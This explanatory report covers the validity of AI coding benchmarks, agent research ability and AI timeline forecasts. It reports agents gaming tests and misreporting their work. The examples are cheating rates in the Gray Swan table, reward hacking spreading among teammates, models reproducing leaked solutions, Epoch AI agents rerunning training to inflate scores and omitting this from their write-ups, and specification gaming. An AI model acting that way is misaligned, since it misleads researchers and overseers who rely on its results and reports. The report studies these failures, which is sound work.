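OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their instructions, the models' attempts and the tests. AI agents with access to the project's code then investigated each flagged task several times before a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers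 reviewed each flagged task. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). From these results, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

OpenAI sorted the defects into four categories:

- Overly strict tests require a particular implementation that the prompt does not specify.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
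- Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.

Low-coverage tests raise scores, while the other defects mostly lower them. The engineers considered low coverage the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

The 30% estimate could be too low, because the detailed review covered only tasks that the filter had flagged and so missed any defects in the rest. It could also be too high, because people who review only suspicious tasks may be more inclined to find fault. An independent audit of the whole benchmark, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

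The engineers counted about 25% of the tasks as having a main defect that should make a correct solution fail, yet the best model passed 80.3%. Even if it solved all the remaining tasks, it must also have passed 37 that had an unfair test or prompt, about 5% of the total. It may have guessed what the developers wanted from the surrounding code, or it may have seen their solutions.

Tests that reject correct code lower agents' scores for writing programs, so they cannot explain why agents seem better at writing programs than at testing them. Correcting these tests would make the difference larger. TestSuiteBench, which measures both skills, is also less likely to reject correct code, because Egashira and colleagues repeatedly revised the specifications and then fixed remaining problems by hand in 34 cases.

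### Leaked solutions and cheating

SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects that are also used to train models. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one, a Django task, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

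OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the developer's fix or specific wording from the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identifier. The experiment shows that all three were trained on part of the benchmark, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

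Agents can also find solutions while they work. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task using information that the evaluators did not intend it to have and that it would not have in a realistic setting. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied existing solutions, and Scale Labs changed SWE Atlas in July 2026 for a similar reason.

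Some models cheat far more often than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows nine of the 20 models, and some of the rates come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
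|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The small differences are uncertain. According to Faisal, Gray Swan repeated each scenario five times, so the 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra may be a single run. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

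An agent can cheat only where a benchmark makes it possible, so these rates can't simply be subtracted from a coding score. The rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash is a good reason to examine its runs before trusting a high score, such as its 53.7% on SWE Atlas, but it is not evidence that the model cheated on that benchmark. Agents had less opportunity to cheat in TestSuiteBench, because they had no internet access and never saw the mutants.

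The same model may also cheat more in one setting than in another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models working in groups. When the instructions promised to accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round. The share was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate get away with cheating. Measured cheating rates can also be too low. The UK government's AI Security Institute treats the rates from its cybersecurity tests as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss some cases.

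### Do higher mutation scores mean more real bugs found?

Even if a benchmark's tasks are fair and agents don't cheat, it is useful only if its scores reflect something that matters. For tests, that is mainly whether they catch real bugs. Two earlier studies, mostly of human-written tests, cast doubt on whether coverage and mutation scores show this. A larger test suite tends to run more code, kill more mutants and find more bugs, so both scores can rise with the number of bugs found just because of size. Among suites of equal size, most of the correlation between the scores and bug detection disappeared.

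*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) repeated the analysis for AI-written tests. As in the study of misleading code by Zhao and colleagues, eleven models wrote test suites for 318 Java methods from both the faulty and the repaired code. Two models ran both with and without reasoning. The suites contained 101,123 tests in total. A suite counted as detecting the real bug if at least one test failed on the faulty version and passed on the repaired one.

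The researchers then calculated how closely coverage and mutation scores tracked the share of real bugs detected. A correlation of 1 would mean that a score rose in perfect step with that share, and the researchers called anything below 0.4 weak.

| What they compared | Coverage and real bugs | Mutation score and real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, with tests written from correct code | Moderate to strong (0.86 for branch coverage) | Strong (0.86) |
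| Different sets of tests by one model, written from correct code | Weak | Weak |
| Tests written from faulty code | Weak | Does not apply |

The results between models did not depend much on test suite size. The correlation between mutation scores and detection of real bugs was 0.70 with 3 tests per suite, 0.70 with 5 and 0.83 with 10. The researchers suggest that a model writes more tests for a method that needs more, whereas the earlier studies varied suite size artificially by drawing tests from a common pool.

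Mutation testing does not apply to faulty code because it starts with tests that pass on the current program, which excludes any test that has found an existing bug. A high mutation score is therefore a sign that the tests would catch future mistakes, but only if the current code is correct.

The correlation of 0.86 is based on only 13 model settings. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.59 to 0.96, and that is too narrow if different settings of the same model tend to give similar results. All the models date from 2024 or 2025.

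Opus 5's score of 55.5% in TestSuiteBench therefore does not mean that its tests would catch 55.5% of real bugs. The score is reasonable evidence that Opus 5's tests would catch more real bugs than those of GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 19.3%, but much weaker evidence of an advantage over GPT-6 Astra, which scored 50.1%. Even the comparison with Luna depends on the correlation holding in a different setting. In the replication study, the mutants were simple and the models could see the code, while the agents in TestSuiteBench faced narrowly targeted mutants and saw only a specification.

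A single test can also have a respectable mutation score while missing an obvious case. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (Leith, 2026) describes a test of a function that handles lowercase and uppercase words separately. The test checks only uppercase words, yet it killed more than half of the mutants, because 35 of the 37 changed the code around the two cases rather than the cases themselves. Low scores are still useful for finding weak tests. When Leith had AI agents inspect 42 of the lowest-scoring tests in the same project, the agents found defects in five, compared with none in the 25 highest-scoring tests.

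### What would a competent engineer score?

An engineer's score on TestSuiteBench would depend heavily on the time allowed. The median reference suite has 679 tests, so a person would have to write almost two a minute to finish within the agents' six-hour limit. An engineer given six hours might well score below Opus 5, which took 37 minutes on average, but might do much better with several weeks. Nobody has published either result, so we can't tell from the 55.5% whether Opus 5 tests worse than a person.

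Benchmarks of test writing use different standards, and only some include a human baseline, a score for people's work on the same measure.

| Benchmark or study | What it compares the AI-written tests with |
|---|---|
| TestSuiteBench | A reference suite that catches every mutant by construction |
| TEBench | The developers' own edits, which count as correct by definition |
| SWE Atlas | Criteria that experts wrote for each task |
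| ObligBench | Lists of inputs and code changes that a program generates |
| TestEvo-Bench | Developers' tests of the same changes, scored in the same way |
| *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* | Human-written suites for the same projects, scored in the same way |

In TestEvo-Bench and *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests*, the agents did about as well as the developers or better. The other standards define a perfect answer but do not show how close an engineer would come to it. Even the two human baselines are imperfect, because the developers wrote their tests during ordinary work, without trying for a high mutation score.

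Leith made one of the most detailed direct comparisons of AI-written and human-written tests in August 2026. The AI-written tests came from Extractor, a program for analysing Apple software that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for him over several weeks. Leith gave no detailed instructions about testing, and 78% of the time the agent wrote or edited tests without being asked. The human-written tests came from Django and pandas, two large, long-established projects.

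| Measure | Extractor (Claude) | Django (people) | pandas (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that fail when the code change they came with is undone | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| Mutants of the changed code that the test kills | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Mutants of all the code under test that the test kills | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
| Mutation score of the whole suite | 58.8% | 58.3% (one package) | not measured |

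On these measures, Claude's tests were about as good as the human ones. A separate design review was slightly less favourable, finding moderate flaws in 19.4% of Claude's tests, compared with 12.9% for Django and 14.8% for pandas. Critical flaws were rare in all three. Tests that Claude models wrote for two other open-source projects killed 44.8% and 58.8% of the mutants of the code under test, so the results for Extractor do not seem to be a fluke.

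The comparison has important limits. The three programs differ, and Extractor's code may be easier to test. If a change introduced a new function, undoing it makes any test of that function fail, even a weak one, so the tests in the first row look better than they are. All four measures also treat the current code as correct, so a test that passes only when a bug is present could score as well as a sound one.

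*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference in favour of AI, but under unequal conditions. Tests by Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 20 of 29 real Python bugs, while the projects' existing tests detected 5. The model had access to the bug description and the developer's fix, whereas people had written the existing tests without knowing about the bug. Vathana and colleagues expect the advantage to disappear without that information. The result shows that a model can write a good regression test once someone has found and fixed a bug, but not that it would have found the bug itself.

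Much of the gap between 55% and a perfect mutation score is therefore probably not a difference between AI and people. The human-written tests for the Django package and in TestEvo-Bench also scored below 60%, with simpler mutants than those in TestSuiteBench. When both had the code, recent agents and people wrote tests of similar quality. None of these comparisons measured how well people write tests from a specification alone, or how often they mistake faulty behaviour for correct behaviour. The evidence that AI-written tests are weak is strongest in those two situations, and engineers may have an advantage in them because they often know what the software is for.

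### A checklist for reading a claimed gap

Five questions help in judging a claim that AI falls short at some kind of engineering work.

- **Which model did the researchers test, and when?** The best Claude score on SWE Atlas rose by about 30 percentage points during 2026.
- **How much reasoning effort did the model use?** In TestSuiteBench, the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's scores at the lowest and highest settings tested was nearly three times the gap between the two best agents.
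- **Which scaffold did it run in, and on what hardware?** CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, documents both. The researchers also checked their setup by reproducing the result that OpenAI had published for GPT-5.4.
- **Are the tasks valid?** Someone should have checked that correct work passes and incomplete work fails, and searched the runs for leaked solutions and cheating.
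- **How well do people do?** A fair comparison gives them the same information, a stated amount of time and the same grading.

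## Do these gaps hold back the automation of software and AI research?

When AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest limits how much faster the whole job can go. This bottleneck is the main reason to expect weak testing to slow the automation of software and AI research. Agents can write code many times faster than people, but if people still have to check it, checking takes up a growing share of the time.

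Computer scientists know the calculation as Amdahl's law. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, then

**overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)**

Suppose the online shop's programmers need ten days for a new feature, eight to write it and two to check it. An agent that writes ten times faster cuts the eight days to 0.8. Checking still takes two days, so the feature takes 2.8 days, about 3.6 times faster than before. Checking's share of the total time rises from 20% to 71%. Even if writing took no time, the feature would still take two days, so the speed-up cannot exceed fivefold.

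| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share goes 10 times faster | Upper limit, however fast the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The limit on overall speedup rises steeply as the share of work that agents can't do shrinks. Once agents are fast, taking over the last few percent of the work matters more than getting faster.

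The formula leaves out several ways around the bottleneck. Programmers can check one part of the feature while the agent writes the next, so that the whole feature takes little more than two days. Better tools can speed up the checking, and halving the checking time would raise the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 5.6. The team can also skip the checks and finish in 0.8 days, but then customers will find the faults that the checks would have caught.

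The formula can also be too optimistic. If the agent's code is harder to review than a colleague's and checking takes four days instead of two, the speed-up falls to 2.1. Faults missed in review can also slow later work, as they did in the chains of 20 requests.

### More code, but few extra releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how far the gains from AI carry through to finished software. Using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, they compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The table shows their combined effect.

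| Measure | Level after adopting AI tools (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. That comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because only the commit figure includes the effect of agents that work alone. According to Eastwood's MIT Sloan School of Management article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the researchers did not estimate how those agents affect releases, because such agents cannot release software. Without them, commits rose by 140%, which is a fairer figure to compare with the 30%.

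Demirer and colleagues estimated how well extra AI output can replace human effort at the next stage (the elasticity of substitution). At an elasticity of 0, extra code would be useless without more human work. Above 1, enough code could eventually make up for a lack of human work. They estimated an elasticity of 0.25, which implies that even unlimited code would increase the number of releases by only a finite amount.

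They also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, though very unevenly. Total use of new apps in their first three months after launch did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

These results do not show that testing is the bottleneck, because developers also have to decide what is worth building, polish it and find users. The data also count each release once, regardless of how much it contains, and leave out software that companies build for their own use.

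*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about checking. The study followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The typical pull request had also become larger, so developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces.

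AI's own contribution was between about 1.5 times and the full 2.09 times. The estimate is a range because part of the increase came in early 2026 for all developers at once, and He and colleagues could not tell how much of that part was due to AI. In code the company had started before 2022, the gain from adopting AI was only about 12% and could be due to chance.

The company's number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, while its number of human reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The company avoided the bottleneck mainly by using AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person other than the author reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a human-written review comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%.

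Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which suggests that a company can reduce human review without an immediate drop in quality. However, the study had no data on defects or outages, and the share of changes undone does not reflect faults that nobody has noticed. The company was also close to an ideal case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects.

In AI research, pull requests made with AI may also get less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors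 may account for it.

### Can agents do research on their own?

Research involves more than writing code, so much faster programming could still leave most of the work to people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had been trained on the paper that introduced SDPO. Each had no internet access and 3,000 hours of time on GPUs, the chips used to train AI models.

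Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing baseline, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, it achieved 15%. Sol also seems to have copied the method from earlier ones. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents overstated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. Both recognised in their logs that this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned them only briefly, and Sol left its own reruns out. A researcher who relied on either write-up would have believed that the method worked.

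Two newer models probably encountered SDPO during training, so their results are weak evidence of whether they can invent a method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt to implement SDPO after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original result, so even models that had probably seen the method had trouble making it work.

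Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents more freedom and had experts judge the results. They took the main research questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked it to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers.

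The agents did all the engineering without help, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the researchers' eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

One question was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agent tried several detectors on small or artificial datasets and dropped each after it failed. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap", because a few failed attempts do not show that every attempt must fail. The agent ruled out all its approaches within 14 hours and finished with 59% of its model budget unspent.

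The failure was partly one of self-checking, but unlike in the silent misses in coding, the checks did find problems. The agents had another copy of the model review their drafts. It never recommended acceptance and raised many of the experts' objections, but the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims rather than starting again with a better design. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it. If so, developers could use AI reviewers' judgements to train agents. But both papers were poor, so the experiment could not show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

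Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in the final papers. The agents mostly gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The findings may differ because Epoch AI's agents had a score to raise.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, though, the agent made most of the same mistakes. They also note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may partly explain its poor result in Epoch AI's experiment.

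Some of these weaknesses may be temporary. Kirgis and colleagues say that agents have trouble changing their approach, and cite as evidence an Epoch AI test in which models did not improve at a complex board game with practice. *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* (Ou) reports that Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models now improve substantially over ten games. However, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of its employees.

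### When something outside the model can check the work

An agent does not need to notice its own mistakes if something else reliably catches them. In mathematics, a program called Lean can do this by verifying each step of a proof written in its formal language. In 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated mathematical results with proofs checked in Lean.

When Lean accepts a model's proof, people can rely on Lean's check instead of trusting the model. But a person still has to confirm that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians wanted to prove, much as a tester has to confirm that an assertion matches the requirement.

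The check has to be very reliable if most attempts fail. Suppose one attempt in 100 is correct. A check that accepts it but also wrongly accepts 5% of the faulty attempts will let through about five of those, so most of the accepted work is wrong. AI code reviewers are far from reliable enough. In the experiment by Cuadron and Gupta, even the best one accepted most of the wrong versions.

Some AI research can be checked almost as clearly as a formal proof. In the nanoGPT speedrun, participants try to train a small language model to a fixed test score as quickly as possible. Kirgis and colleagues list an experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect in which agents beat the human baseline on this task. In later runs without internet access, Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method, but combining known methods well can still make training faster.

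*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) applies the same principle to ideas. Its system implements hundreds of ideas from language models, runs them in parallel and returns the results. A model that cannot judge its own ideas can learn from these experiments which ones are good, if there is money for the computing time.

People also benefit from better models on such tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot study of a single task. It compared two models, so the benefit over working without AI could be larger.

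### Which parts of AI research have such a check?

Much of AI research can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof or a stopwatch measures speed. The table sorts some common tasks by how well something outside the agent can check them.

| Task | Available check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model faster | A clock and a minimum quality score | Tricks that exploit the rules |
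| Lowering training loss, a measure of a model's prediction errors | The loss on data kept out of training | Lucky runs, and gains that do not make the model more useful |
| Reproducing a published result | The published figures | Errors in the original study |
| Designing a sound experiment | Expert review and later replication | Flaws that the reviewers overlook |
| Choosing a worthwhile question | Expert judgement, and whether later work builds on the answer | Much of the value, which may take years to appear |

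A score alone is not a reliable check, because an agent can raise it in ways the researchers did not intend. Epoch AI's experiment had a clear score, and both agents inflated it. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Fable 5 achieved the best result on another training-speed task but gamed the specification, meaning it satisfied the task's wording while defeating its purpose. Researchers can make this harder by withholding the final test data from the agent and repeating the winning run themselves. Repeating the run would expose a lucky result, and it usually takes much less compute than the search that produced the result.

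The bottleneck argument therefore depends on how much of AI progress comes from work that a program can score, which Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. If most progress comes from many small improvements to speed and benchmark scores, agents could contribute a great deal even if they still judge their own work poorly. If progress depends instead on new questions and well-designed experiments, people would still have to do much of the checking.

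AI companies report that agents already do a large share of the work. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that much of science consists of choosing a direction, running experiments and checking whether the results make sense, and that AI is getting good at these skills. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol did the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Anthropic says people make less than 10% of the decisions about a project's direction.

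Both companies benefit from appearing to be ahead, and outsiders cannot easily check such statements. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page technical report on the models does not mention Sol's part in training Luna. Anthropic's percentage is hard to use in the formula because it counts decisions rather than time. A decision about direction might take a researcher weeks, and a wrong one could waste months of an agent's work.

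AI can speed up the work without taking over the whole job, however. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report partly for overlooking the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated. In the online shop example, the work went 3.6 times faster even though people still did all the checking.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, tried to estimate how much coding agents had sped up work at Anthropic. The company reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa applied several economic models, and all of them implied that the agents had more than doubled the researchers' effective output.

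The estimate depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old. That is doubtful, because code grew much faster than releases in the study by Demirer and colleagues. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Under the simpler bottleneck formula, making coding eight times faster would double the researchers' output only if coding had taken at least 57% of their time.

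Reliable checks would not remove every limit. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study by Kirgis and colleagues, lists computing power and the need for data from real-world experiments as possible further bottlenecks. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for training runs that agents cannot shorten, the formula limits the speed-up to a factor of 2, even if the agents never make a mistake. Agents could avoid some of the waiting by running more experiments at once, but only if the company has enough chips.

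## What do forecasters make of the gaps?

In November 2026, a group of AI forecasters predicted that AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Sceptics reply that agents still fail at routine engineering and that research is harder. The two sides mainly disagree about how soon agents will be reliable on work that no program can score.

### From unreliable code to distant timelines

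Sceptics conclude that AI is not close to replacing senior researchers, because nobody can trust it with a junior engineer's routine work. A company that replaced its researchers would have to let AI run experiments for weeks without anyone checking the code. Much of that work is ordinary engineering, in which one unnoticed mistake can invalidate a result. Agents that miss more than two fifths of planted faults and write tests that often pass on wrong code would make many such mistakes. Training has also improved models most where a program can check the answer, which is rarely possible when a researcher chooses a question or interprets a result.

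OpenAI's own figures partly support this. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, and 79% of checks on training runs. But they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

The argument is weaker where it relies on AI acquiring skills in the same order as people. A person who forgets to test a command with two files is unlikely to prove a new theorem, but AI models have produced new proofs while agents still make that kind of omission. Failure at an easy task is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can do a particular hard one. It is more relevant to whether agents could replace researchers entirely, because that would require them to do every necessary task, including the ones they are worst at.

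### How the sceptics' predictions have fared

Software agents improved faster than some sceptics predicted in 2025, and the best Claude score on SWE Atlas nearly doubled during 2026. Those sceptics expected agents to improve slowly because developers had millions of books to train models on but no comparable record of people carrying out tasks on computers. Sceptics also pointed out that models had made no new discoveries, which was true until OpenAI's results in mathematics.

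They also cited a METR study in which programmers became 19% less productive when using an AI assistant. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI later raised developers' output, at least as measured by merged pull requests.

Sceptics' prediction about reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has held up better. They expected it to make models reliable on tasks that are easy to check but not to carry over well to other work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest tests, which included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring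 philosophical arguments.

The sceptics' longer-range forecasts cannot be judged yet. Some expected human-level AI no earlier than about 2030, and the most confident gave it less than a 0.1% chance of arriving within seven years. Their mistake about agents is a good reason to doubt such confidence, but it does not show that human-level AI is near.

### What does METR's time horizon measure?

Many forecasts rely on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time:

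**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / 50% horizon)ᵏ)**

The number *k* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts success rates of 50% and 80%.

A model's 50% and 80% time horizons can differ greatly. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a *k* of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would have a 95% chance of success only on tasks under four minutes, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about half a minute. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one accurately.

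A 50% horizon of two hours means that a model is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. It doesn't measure how long the model can work alone, and models often finish much faster than people. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

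METR's human times are also for people new to the project. An engineer who already knows the code would usually be faster, so an eight-hour horizon does not correspond to a day of that engineer's work.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the 50% horizon, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recently it has doubled about every four months, a roughly eightfold increase each year. The paper attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, which counts against the idea that reliability is a fixed weakness of language models.

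The best models have since become too capable for METR's original tasks to measure reliably. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks.

The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

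Even a steady growth rate in time horizons can be misleading. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth came from the easier increase.

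### Twelve minutes or 27 hours?

The horizon looks much shorter on AI companies' own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of agents. One estimate puts the 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

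Part of that difference exists because the companies' figures are for different models from the one the estimate is based on. When Naam matched the models, the estimates were still 33 and 41 times the internal figures. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

The 26.7-hour figure is an estimate converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and METR did not measure it directly. Critics have also suggested to Naam that Anthropic's models may be far ahead of the others, and that some real tasks are impossible.

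Impossible tasks could greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon even if the agent is no less capable. Suppose that 15% of the requests an agent receives are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed at 80% of all requests, it has to complete 94% of the possible ones. On GPT-5's curve, this would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than 5, while the 50% horizon would fall only from 137 minutes to about 88.

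The OpenAI figures fit this pattern. An agent that completes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of roughly two to three hours, which is 10 to 15 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon of 12 minutes. For GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the 50% horizon was 5.5 times the 80% horizon. The comparison is rough because the two OpenAI figures may not cover the same tasks, but it suggests that agents fail at many short tasks as well as long ones on real work.

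Whatever the cause, a company cannot leave such work to agents unless it can find the failures. METR's maintainer study likewise found a much shorter time horizon when success required a maintainer's approval.

### Why the AI Futures Project expects 2027

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is the latest forecast from the AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. All the forecasters now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

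The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%. They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

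| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, restricted to scenarios that match the 1.7 times | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste (skill at choosing and designing experiments), continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's effect on research speed per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
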